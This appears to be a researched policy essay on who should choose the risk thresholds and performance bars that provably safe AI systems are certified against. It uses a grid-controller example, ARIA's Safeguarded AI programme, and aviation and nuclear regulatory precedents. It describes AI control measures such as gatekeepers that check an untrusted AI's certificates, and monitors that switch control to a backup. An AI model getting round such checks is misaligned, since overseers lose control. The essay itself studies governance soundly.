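# Who should set risk thresholds and performance bars for verified AI systems

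## What a verified AI system guarantees, and the numbers someone must choose

A verified AI system has a checkable mathematical guarantee about its behaviour, relative to a stated model of its surroundings. Researchers also call such systems "guaranteed safe" or "provably safe". The approach borrows from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must show by calculation, as well as by testing, that dangerous failures are rarer than a stated rate. For AI, the guarantee is usually an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of less than one in a million per hour of operation that the system breaks a safety rule.

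A proof can establish that an AI system stays below a given risk threshold. People still have to choose that threshold and how much useful work the system must do before anyone should switch it on, because a proof cannot settle either. Their choices determine how much danger other people live with.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI, the field's central concept, by three components. A world model describes the system's environment mathematically. A safety specification states formally which outcomes count as violations. A verifier checks the system against the specification inside the world model and produces a quantitative guarantee. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, overstating the dangers where feasible, and the specification to encode "societal risk criteria,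 which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

That last requirement puts a political condition inside a technical definition, and the paper does not develop that condition much further. Under its formal definition, a system qualifies when the verifier's result "lies in some permissible set", but the paper does not specify the set. If the result is a probability of violation, the permissible set runs from zero to the highest tolerated probability, written ε (epsilon), so choosing the set means choosing ε.

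### The guarantee, worked on an electricity grid

An AI controller could balance a national electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from second to second. Britain's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), which falls whenever demand exceeds supply, for instance when a large power station fails without warning. At 48.8 Hz, automatic relays begin to disconnect customers to keep the rest of the system running. Operators pay for spare capacity to stay well above that point. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, put the cost of balancing in Britain at over £3 billion a year, and argued that operators tend to be cautious because they lack detailed knowledge of how close the grid is to a blackout. A controller that forecast demand better and timed battery use more precisely could save some of that money, but it could also cause a blackout.

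The world model for this controller consists of equations and probabilities that describe how fast frequency falls after a loss of a given size, how often each power station or undersea cable fails, how much wind to expect, and what households do when a football match ends. Some of these have no trustworthy probability, so the modeller can instead enter a range of possibilities, and the guarantee must then hold for every one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this for human behaviour in particular, because they doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and legibly.

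The safety specification expresses "keep the lights on" as a condition that a computer can evaluate, such as "frequency does not fall below 48.8 Hz". The verifier then computes an upper limit on the probability of breaking that condition and issues a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check.

For one kind of certificate, an AI searches for a function that gives every possible state of the grid a danger score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in every state that violates the specification, and under the controller's actions it must never rise on average from one moment to the next. If a function meets these conditions, the probability of ever reaching a violation is at most the score of the grid's starting state. For example, a starting score of 0.001 proves that the probability is at most one in a thousand.

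Such a function can be very hard to find but is much easier to check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), relies on this difference. An untrusted black-box AI can do the searching, because the program that accepts or rejects the result is simple enough for people to verify by hand.

The full requirement on the controller has two lines:

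P(violation during the period, given the world model) ≤ ε

performance of the controller ≥ performance of the baseline + required margin

The baseline is the existing system or human practice, here the control room with its present software. Without the second line, a controller that kept every reserve plant running all year could pass, meeting a very strict ε while saving nothing. Dalrymple's design also trades performance for safety. When the verifier cannot certify the high-performing controller in some situation, a safer backup takes over, and performance is lower for as long as it runs. The first line also matters commercially. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting a promising form of machine learning for coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and home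 batteries.

### Why test results are a weaker kind of evidence

Developers mostly establish the safety of AI by sampling. An evaluator asks the system a finite set of questions, estimates how often its answers are unsafe, and approves release if that share is below some p per cent. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple objected that these tests give good evidence of a problem when they find one, but that passing them gives very little evidence about untested inputs. He wanted the p per cent limit to hold across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Neither method determines p, so someone must choose it.

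Sampling also takes too long when the limit is strict. To conclude with 95% confidence that the grid controller violates its specification less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of trial without a violation, or 342 years. They could run the trial in a simulator instead, but then the result would depend on the simulator, which is itself a world model.

Trial conditions also have to resemble the conditions of use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record is no longer a guide to the car's safety once other motorists learn to drive aggressively around it. For the grid, Dalrymple imagines a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. A proof covers that combination, even if no tester thought of it, but only if the world model includes it.

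### Seven choices the proof leaves open

Suppose a regulator receives the grid proof, complete and correct. Seven of its inputs are still somebody's decision.

| Choice | On the grid | Mainly factual, or a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Disconnected customers only, or also damaged equipment and higher bills | Value judgement |
| Tolerated violation probability (ε) | One in a million per hour, or ten times that | Value judgement |
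| Period | An hour, a year, or the controller's working life | Mainly factual: arithmetic converts one into another, though a yearly average can hide dangerous winter evenings |
| Number of systems covered | One grid, or every grid that buys the controller | Mainly factual, except for whether all of them share one limit |
| Confidence required in the world model | How well its predictions must match real disturbances | How reliable the model is: factual. How reliable it must be: value judgement |
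| Baseline | Today's control room, or the best control room that money could buy | How each performs: factual. Which one to use: value judgement |
| Performance bar | Any saving at all, or a tenth off the balancing bill | Value judgement |

The definition of harm matters most, because ε applies to whatever that definition covers. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal version in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The modeller supplies the default. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple offered a specification that counts an injury only if the person would have escaped it had the AI done nothing. That default works badly for a power grid. If the controller does nothing and nobody else steps in, the grid collapses, so hardly any blackout that the controller caused would count as harm. The modeller would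 have to use today's control room as the default instead, and then decide whether a household that already loses power every few years is harmed by one more outage.

A specification can also be too narrow to cover the relevant danger. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first of its kind caused by overvoltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), which covered the final investigation by Europe's grid operators. A specification that covers only frequency sets no limit on voltage, and a world model built for it could omit the mechanism that caused the blackout.

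Britain's electricity grid already has an implicit ε, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) publishes estimates of it each year. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) estimates that, under its recommended policy, grid frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years, or 3.8 times per million hours. An AI controller held to an ε of one in a million per hour could allow such falls only about a quarter as often.

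NESO calculated that 200 megawatts of additional fast-acting reserve would cost £3.23 million a year and reduce how often grid frequency falls to 49.2 Hz from once in 7 years to once in 23. A second 200 megawatts would cost about as much again but reduce it only to once in 30. NESO chose to add only the first 200 megawatts, which it called the most balanced option. Engineers can estimate the costs and probabilities, but how much reserve to buy depends on what avoiding a blackout is worth. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, written for the energy regulator Ofgem, noted that it is hard to put a value on lost supply that all stakeholders accept.

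Another weakness of a single ε is that it treats every violation alike. A twenty-minute power cut in a few districts and the collapse of the whole grid both break the 48.8 Hz rule. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a more detailed limit, the societal risk curve, which states how many adverse events of each magnitude society will accept per year. Safety engineers often draw it as an F-N curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people against N. NESO's estimates form a rough curve of this type, with the depth of the fall in grid frequency in place of deaths: 1.85 events a year at 49.5 Hz, one in 23 years at 49.2 Hz, and one in 30 years at 48.8 Hz. Setting a curve takes more judgement than setting one ε, because someone must decide how much rarer an accident with a thousand deaths should be than one with ten.

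### From an hourly limit to a yearly risk

One in a million per hour sounds negligible. A year has 8,760 hours, so for a controller that only just meets the limit, and whose hours are independent of one another, the chance of at least one violation in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^8,760 ≈ 0.87%

Over a 20-year working life, the chance grows to about 16%. If the vendor sells the controller to 100 separate grids and the controllers fail independently, the exponent becomes 876,000 and the chance of at least one violation within the year is about 58%. To keep that chance to 1% per year, each controller would have to meet a limit of roughly one in 87 million per hour.

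A failure probability ε is close to meaningless without a time period and a number of systems. "One in a million per hour" and "more likely than not to fail somewhere this year" can describe the same fleet, so a developer who chooses the units can choose the description that sounds safer.

Independent failure is itself an assumption about the world. If all 100 controllers run the same software and the same flaw brings them down together, the chance of any violation in a year drops back to 0.87%, but a violation means a hundred blackouts at once. The expected number of violations is about 0.88 a year whether the controllers fail independently or together, so a limit per controller cannot distinguish the two cases, but a societal risk curve for the fleet can. Bell raised this concern about shared flaws in the existing British grid, where similar control software on many batteries and wind farms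 could cause the same error in many places.

### When the world model is wrong

All of these figures hold inside the world model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, and suppose, pessimistically, that a violation follows within the year whenever it is. The total yearly risk is then

0.99 × ε + 1%

The total is 1.86% when ε is 0.87% a year. Tightening ε to 0.1% lowers the total to 1.10%, and tightening it to 0.01% lowers the total to 1.01%, but no value of ε takes it below 1%. Past that point, money spent on a stricter proof would barely reduce the total, while the same money spent on a better model could reduce it substantially. The 1% floor rests on the pessimistic assumption that every model error leads to a violation. If only one in ten did, the floor would be 0.1%.

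Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this for errors that can occur at any time. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ (delta) in each of n steps, a controller proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. For hourly steps over a year, a δ of one in a million gives at least a 99.1% probability of safety. The model's hourly chance of being wrong therefore has to be about as low as the hourly risk limit it supports.

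Real models do not come with a known δ. In its 2025 report, NESO reviewed how often severe simultaneous failures happen and revised its estimate for the worst group from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. The calculated risk of a fall to 49.2 Hz, before any extra reserve, went from once in 27 years to once in 7.3 years. NESO pointed out that the grid had not become less secure. The calculated risk rose almost fourfold because one input had changed. A certificate issued the year before would have been mathematically valid, but for an inaccurate model of the grid.

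*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concluded that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer that a world model is safe to rely on, because errors in sensing, memory, planning or control can still lead to unsafe decisions. In a related demand, Bell asked NESO for evidence that its simulations reproduce a wide range of real events.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down where a regulator can challenge them. They also propose monitors that check for signs that the model is wrong and switch control to a trusted backup. Both replies are fair, but they leave open how good a model must be. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, with an opaque learned simulator at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited at level 3, and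 one that is provably faithful to physical law at level 4. Someone must choose which level a national grid requires, just as someone must choose ε, and by the arithmetic above, the choice of level can matter more.

### Who could choose

Proofs of software used to be scarce. Specialists could verify a small operating-system kernel, but the effort rose steeply with the size of the system. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, expected AI tools to change that. She cited an AI model that rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit on its own, which would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks, and warned that the ability to verify software had not kept pace with the ability to write it. ARIA is funding tools meant to close that gap, with fleets of AI agents producing proofs far larger than earlier ones. She argues that as proving scales up, trust concentrates in "the specs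 and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit those most carefully. She also treats acceptable risk as a choice that the people it affects must see as legitimate. A proof can be valid even when the number it relies on was badly chosen, and it may persuade people who never look at the number.

Four kinds of body could make the choice:

- Regulators set a limit under powers that a legislature has given them, and can enforce it.
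- Standards bodies gather experts, many of them from industry, to write a limit into a technical standard.
- Developers set thresholds for their own systems and decide for themselves when a system has met them.
- Public deliberation puts the question to citizens, through surveys or through groups chosen by lot that hear evidence first.

Each body can be judged on expertise, legitimacy and resistance to capture. Expertise means understanding the world model well enough to know what a number implies and whether anyone can meet it. Legitimacy means that those bound by a decision accept its authority, which depends on who took part, how they decided and whether anyone can contest the result. Resistance to capture is how hard it would be for regulated companies to make the body serve their interests instead of the public's.

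Existing practice combines the routes. In 2025 NESO proposed to save £96 million a year by running the British grid with less inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machinery, which slows swings in frequency. Four members of a standards panel voted for the proposal and three abstained. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), the regulator's page on the case, records fifteen responses to a consultation open to anyone, about a third of them supportive. Ofgem could not reach a conclusion at first, asked NESO for more evidence, and approved the policy in May 2026.

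Under the British security standard, NESO's report is supposed to define which frequency deviations are tolerable, but Bell could not find a clear definition there. He recommended that NESO and the industry discuss what combination of probability and impact is acceptable, to inform the reports after 2026.

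## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme framed the question

Bell's question about acceptable risk concerned an existing grid. ARIA, which Parliament created to fund ambitious research, raised the same question for AI systems that nobody had yet built. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's first plan was fairly concrete, though incomplete, about who should decide what risk is acceptable, and the later plans are vaguer.

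### The gate and the board

In the 2024 thesis that launched the programme, Dalrymple, its first director, set out to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets another AI act only after checking its safety guarantee. He saw a danger that engineers could certify a bad specification, and that the people it affects might have had no say in it. He therefore added a "sociotechnical gate" to the machine-learning part of the programme. In his diagram of the workflow, the results of a collective deliberation about risks and benefits go to a language model, which drafts changes to the formal specification, and people review every change.

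The gate was to develop processes for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications. It was also to suggest bargaining solutions, which are formulas for a compromise between people who want different things, and to make go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release or publication. The wording leaves it unclear whether the stakeholder groups would make those decisions themselves, which would give affected people a veto, or whether the researchers running the gate on an ARIA contract would make them after hearing the groups. Dalrymple did not explain how the groups would be chosen or what would happen if they disagreed.

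Dalrymple also wanted a "diverse board" for the single UK institution that was to do the machine-learning work. The board would govern decisions to publish algorithms, models or code and to release products. He worried that the work would make AI easier to misuse, and that nobody could take back a leaked model. The board's sole mission was to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity "substantially exceed the risks". The gate had a slightly weaker test, that benefits exceed risks in expectation. Both bodies had a say over releases, but the thesis has no rule for cases where one approves and the other refuses.

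Neither test sets a tolerated probability of violation, ε. Suppose a grid controller saves £500 million a year and causes, on average, £400 million a year of blackout damage. It passes a test of expected benefit, regardless of who suffers the blackouts. But an ε of one in a million per hour could rule it out, because that limit stays the same however much the controller saves.

The thesis contains one explicit limit. Dalrymple's sample specification with a do-nothing default requires the probability of harm to stay below 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. He didn't explain the figure or specify the period it covers. It was only an example and he shouldn't be held to it, but a placeholder like this could survive into a real specification.

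In August 2024 Dalrymple moved the sociotechnical work out of the machine-learning part and grouped it with the programme's tools. He expected several academic groups to do it openly, while the machine-learning work was to be a single, secured effort. The revised thesis kept the go/no-go decisions but dropped the clause about benefits exceeding risks. Moving the sociotechnical work probably weakened those decisions, because decision-makers inside the organisation that builds the models can hold back a release, whereas outside academics can only advise unless that organisation agrees to be bound.

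### Three performance bars with three baselines

Dalrymple argued that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The programme therefore also needed performance bars, and the 2024 thesis has three.

The final demonstration was to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The machine-learning team had to show, in simulation, a controller that beat "non-certified baselines" on performance and on resilience to adverse events. This second test could be much harder. On the electricity grid, the first would mean outperforming today's control room, while the second could mean outperforming the best AI controller that has no proof. Groups working on applications were to build the performance metrics for judging the machine-learning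 work. ARIA meant to recruit them from entrepreneurs and organisations that wanted to sell products made with the tools, so they would have known their fields well and had a commercial interest in where the bar was set.

Dalrymple's third bar required verified systems to offer more than 5% of the potential economic value of unconstrained AI, and the research to take less than 15 years. He argued that if the world came to believe both conditions would be met, rival powers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

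His argument is a game between two players, each of whom chooses "safe" or "mainstream" development. He assumed that mainstream AI ends in an accident, the worst outcome in the model, with a probability of 50%, and safe AI with a probability of 0.6%. A safe player facing a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time. A player who loses the race to a mainstream winner keeps 10% of the value, if there is no accident. Safe development yields a share α₀ of the mainstream value for T years, and the full value after that. With future value discounted at 5.33% a year, the US interest rate when he wrote, the overall share is

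α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T, where γ = 1/1.0533

For a successful programme he took T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%, which makes α about 66%. A player's expected payoffs, on a scale where winning with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1, are then:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

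If a rival develops safely, safe development scores higher than mainstream development (0.66 compared with 0.51), so neither side gains by breaking an agreement. A race is also stable, because mainstream development scores higher when the rival chooses it too (0.28 compared with 0.08). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Dalrymple hoped that a scientific consensus would supply some of that trust.

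The 5% figure depends on how long the restricted period lasts. With his parameters, mutual restraint is stable when α is at least about 0.51. A share of 5% is enough if the restricted period lasts 14 years, but 15 years requires 8.6%. Below about 13 years any share is enough, even zero, because the value that comes afterwards outweighs the wait.

The assumed danger of mainstream AI matters far more. For a 14-year period, the share that safe AI must offer changes as follows:

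| Accident probability with mainstream AI | Share of economic value required |
|---|---|
| 60% | None |
| 50% | 4% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 83% |

Dalrymple chose 50% as the "minimally confident" assumption and defended it with a mathematical argument about what to assume when nothing favours either outcome. He also plotted how the game changes with this probability. When it is low enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Someone who puts the danger at 10% should therefore conclude that verified AI has to be nearly as profitable as unconstrained AI, and that 5% of the profit would be far too low.

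The safe path's accident probability hardly affects the result. Raising it from 0.6% to 5% moves the required share for a 14-year period only from 4% to 9%. The two players would find the path almost as attractive even if it were eight times as dangerous, and everyone outside the game would share the extra risk. Given its assumptions, the model can support a performance bar, but it is nearly useless for choosing a risk threshold.

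### What ARIA asked researchers to do

In October 2024, ARIA (2024) invited economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to work on the sociotechnical questions, and it listed five problems. It offered £3.4 million, just under 6% of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months.

The first was deliberation, where ARIA asked which tools best let representative groups discuss and decide on safety specifications, acceptable risk thresholds and "success conditions". Including success conditions means that these groups would deliberate on the performance bar as well as the risk limit. The second was bargaining between stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled. The third was governance by society, where ARIA asked how to elicit societal risk curves, the F-N curves familiar in nuclear power and aviation, and adapt them to high-stakes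 AI. The fourth was the governance of research organisations, particularly when a release or an experiment might leak powerful malware. The last was how to share the benefits of automation and offset losses such as unemployment, for example with insurance for particular occupations.

ARIA would accept theories, algorithms, philosophical insights or "legally implementable decision-making processes". The planned machine-learning organisation and others like it could adopt such processes through their bylaws. This is the closest the call comes to giving a decision legal force, though developers would still choose whether to adopt a process. Bylaws can bind a company's managers, but the company can usually amend the bylaws.

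ARIA funded six teams, the most the call allowed. ARIA's page on the teams lists their projects, which cover quite different parts of the problem:

| Team | Task |
|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation (Aviv Ovadya) | Design deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications |
| University of Warwick (Markus Brill) | Combine stakeholders' conflicting preferences about risk thresholds and safety conditions |
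| Centre for Future Generations (Alex Petropoulos) | Develop AI-enabled governance models for organisations that do advanced AI research |
| Institute for Law & AI (Cullen O'Keefe) | Work on AI that follows the law |
| University of Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center (Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe, Yang Zhang) | Verify the safety of AI while protecting private information |
| Meaning Alignment Institute (Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe) | Build a research field for better formal models of society |

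Ovadya's and Brill's projects are the most relevant to choosing ε, and Brill's team has since produced formal results on combining risk tolerances. If a specification requires a system to obey the law, as in law-following AI, legislators have already decided part of what counts as harm. But statutes rarely set an acceptable probability of a machine breaking them, so someone would still have to choose that number.

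The AI & Democracy Foundation describes two strands of ARIA-funded work on its *Adoption* web page. One designs deliberative processes for safety specifications and coordinates their use. The other develops ways to build democratic accountability into the governance of AI organisations. Both descriptions cover methods, and neither includes an application or a threshold that a panel has agreed. The foundation's Democracy Levels, a set of milestones towards more democratic AI decisions, appeared in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), before the ARIA grants. An organisation called Arq has since taken over the advanced AI work of the corporate-governance team's host, the Centre for Future Generations, according to the centre's *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*.

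### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track, for which it had set aside £18 million. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the skills the track was meant to develop. He had already come to think that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA instead put its effort into the mathematical tools, which any developer's AI could use.

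The decision was about research strategy, but it also removed the only organisation for which the thesis had proposed a board. That organisation was supposed to be the first to adopt the governance researchers' rules. The researchers could still offer their rules to commercial AI developers, but ARIA lacks the influence over large laboratories that it would have had, as a funder, over its own grantee.

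Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. She judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The 5% condition lost its purpose because it had been part of the case for that consensus. Applications now had to address problems worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in mature use and push the limits of what formal methods can do.

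ARIA put cybersecurity first and dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as power grids. It explained on its programme page that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A safer way to deploy AI reduces risk less if anyone can obtain a dangerous model and deploy it another way. By November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

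This postpones the hardest decisions about thresholds. A proof about software often has a yes-or-no result, for instance that no input can make a program read memory it should not touch, so it may need no ε. People still have to choose which properties to prove and which attackers to assume, but they don't have to decide how many blackouts households must accept. Ammann plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and decisions about thresholds there will again involve probabilities.

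Ammann kept the question of legitimate risk levels and set a demanding goal for it, that specifications should reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This differs from asking the public to decide, because an organisation could claim that people would endorse its threshold on reflection, and critics would struggle to prove it wrong without holding the deliberation. Ammann's account of the sociotechnical work no longer includes go/no-go decisions. It includes regulators, but as recipients of proofs, and she asks how a regulator could trust a vendor's evidence enough to act on it.

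In the sociotechnical call, ARIA had promised another £1 million for a second phase, expected around late 2026, to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI on society. That phase had not opened by 18 November 2026, when ARIA's funding page offered only the cybersecurity call and listed the sociotechnical one as archived. ARIA may have delayed the second phase or dropped it. In May Ammann described the tooling area, which includes the sociotechnical work, as fully funded. The programme ends in 2027, so even a prompt start would leave little more than a year. ARIA seems to give cybersecurity higher priority. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the cybersecurity call, puts the award at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, about what all six sociotechnical teams shared.

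### Who would adopt the number

ARIA's documents describe ways of reaching a threshold in some detail, but they do not identify who could make one binding on a deployed system. The gate and the board are the best evidence against this reading, because both were to take real decisions. The 2024 revision also gave the sociotechnical teams the goal of "setting acceptable risk thresholds". But the board would have governed the releases of one research organisation, which ARIA never created, and the gate had no stated legal power over anyone else. In Britain, Ofgem approves the policy that determines how often grid frequency may fall. None of the plans explains how a stakeholder group's preferred ε would reach Ofgem, or whether Ofgem would have to follow it. Dalrymple imagined that countries or companies would one day check each other's systems against "internationally agreed norms", but did not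 propose who should agree them.

A research funder has good reasons to leave this question open. ARIA cannot regulate anyone, so naming a body would not have given it authority. The right body also depends on the application, since electricity, clinical trials and air traffic already have regulators with their own legal duties. In 2024 there was also no controller to regulate and no estimate of the downsides of a stricter ε. Methods for deliberation and bargaining might help any of these regulators later, so they are a sensible use of £3.4 million.

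However, the methods depend on who decides. In bargaining, for example, the outcome depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose residents want the grid controller's ε to be one in 100 million per hour, the vendor wants one in a million, and the regulator will impose one in ten million if they cannot settle. Any other number is worse for one side, so unless they have something else to trade, the regulator's number applies. If the vendor may instead deploy on its own terms when talks fail, one in a million applies for the same reason. The tolerated risk is ten times higher in the second case, even though the residents' preferences and the bargaining method are the same.

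## How regulators derive a tolerated probability

The regulator's fallback number determines the outcome of that negotiation, so it matters how regulators derive it. Safety regulators in aviation and nuclear power have published much of their reasoning. British aviation officials started from the accident rate of airliners, the US nuclear regulator from the other dangers people live with, and British safety officials from the risks that workers in dangerous jobs tolerate.

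### Civil aviation: sharing out the accident rate

Airliner designers work to a probability limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for each failure that could destroy the aircraft. The British Civil Aviation Authority developed the figure from its work on Concorde in the 1960s, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance.

British officials took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated, roughly, that hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems caused 10% of those accidents, which left one per ten million hours for all such failures together. Then they assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 systems failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

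10⁻⁶ per hour × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Only the accident rate resembles a measurement. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable, because officials had found it "onerous and somewhat impractical" to check the combined probability of every hazard. No step in the derivation addresses whether passengers should accept the existing accident rate.

Suppose one type of airliner flies 50 million hours over its service life. A failure whose probability is exactly at the limit then has about a 5% chance of happening in the fleet. That fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", a failure that nobody anticipates during the total life of the type. But if all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have five catastrophes on average. The FAA does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate. It keeps them because airliners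 built under the whole system of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

The FAA adopted the British approach in guidance in 1982 and aligned its requirements with those of the European authorities later that decade. The FAA's history of the figure attributes every decision to aviation authorities and does not mention passengers.

US regulations require, without giving a number, that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure, however unlikely, cause one. The 10⁻⁹ figure is in the guidance, which does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. Most follow a fairly standard process. They list what could happen if each function of the aircraft failed and grade each outcome by severity. The severity determines the allowed frequency, which is about 10⁻⁵ per hour for a "major" failure, 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one and 10⁻⁹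 for a catastrophic one. Engineers then trace the combinations of faults that could lead to each outcome, calculate their probability, and look for shared causes that would make supposedly independent parts fail together.

The FAA then judges the result. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ will not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For some equipment, the FAA does not use probabilities. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios for analysing cabin safety equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

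### The US nuclear goals: a thousandth of everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expressed its limit as a fraction of the risks people already face. Its 1986 safety goals have two numerical objectives, which the NRC restated in a 2000 staff paper. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents. For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

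If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the objective for prompt deaths works out at one in two million a year. If other accidents became twice as common, a reactor could become twice as dangerous and still meet the objective. Choosing 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.01% is a judgement about how small an added danger must be before people can reasonably disregard it. Both objectives cover only deaths, so an accident that forced a whole city to evacuate but killed nobody would not breach either of them.

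The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, and the reactor company General Atomic made early proposals, which the NRC covers in a 2025 history of the goals. The NRC then drew up its own proposal, issued a first policy statement in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted the final version in 1986. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the 1983 statement as an example of public consultation on a threshold. A regulator can learn from early industry proposals what plants can achieve, but those proposals can also limit the range of options that everyone else debates.

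The goals are a policy statement, not a regulation, so they do not bind plant operators directly. They influence the NRC's own decisions, above all its analysis of whether a new safety requirement for existing plants is worthwhile. The NRC uses the 0.1% figure to decide which requirements to write, and operators get a licence by showing that they meet those requirements, not by proving that their reactor stays under 0.1%.

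### The British limits: what people already tolerate

Britain's figures for tolerable risk originated in the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its chair, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wanted risk evaluation to be based on public opinion, but thought the public had too little information to form one. HSE replied with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it wrote for general readers and revised in 1992.

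HSE found that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and it took that figure as the upper limit for workers. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced higher risks. For members of the public living near a hazardous plant, HSE judged that the limit should be at least ten times stricter, or 1 in 10,000 a year. It did not derive the factor of ten from anything, though it noted that the resulting limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

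The final figure for new nuclear stations came from a second inquiry, in which Michael Barnes examined the plan for a station at Hinkley Point. Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because such stations could broadly achieve it. Barnes also proposed 1 in 5,000 as the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to make that a standard of tolerability because the average depends on which workers the operator counts, and an operator could lower it by including office staff.

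HSE put the general risk of fatal cancer at 1 in 300 a year, so the NRC's 0.1% would allow a British plant to add a risk of 1 in 300,000 a year. That is 30 times stricter than HSE's general limit for the public and three times stricter than its benchmark for new nuclear stations. The comparison is inexact because the NRC's objective covers the population near a plant, while HSE's limit protects each individual.

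An operator whose risk is below HSE's limit must still reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until the cost of another precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues report that in British nuclear regulation, an annual risk to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The ALARP duty applies mainly between those two figures. If a verified grid controller only had to meet a single ε, its vendor would have no such duty, but under the British approach a vendor who could make it ten times safer at little cost would have to do so.

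To show compliance, an operator submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is acceptably safe. Inspectors assess it against published principles, and both sides use calculations of how combinations of faults could release radioactivity. In 1988, HSE put the calculated chance of an uncontrolled release through plant failure at about 1 in a million a year, then widened that to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for factors, such as human error, that nobody could quantify. An AI regulator could make a similar allowance for errors in a world model.

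HSE consulted far more widely than the aviation authorities had. It invited comments on the 1988 document and published all of them, and the Hinkley inquiry examined the document closely in public. When HSE extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable. HSE's officials and advisers still wrote the drafts and chose the numbers that everyone else commented on.

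### The aviation method on a grid controller

The aviation derivation is the easiest to transfer because each step is simple arithmetic. For the grid controller, the existing accident rate can be taken from NESO's estimate that frequency falls to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years. The other two inputs below are invented.

| Step | Airliner | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rate of the accident | 1 per million hours | 3.8 per million hours |
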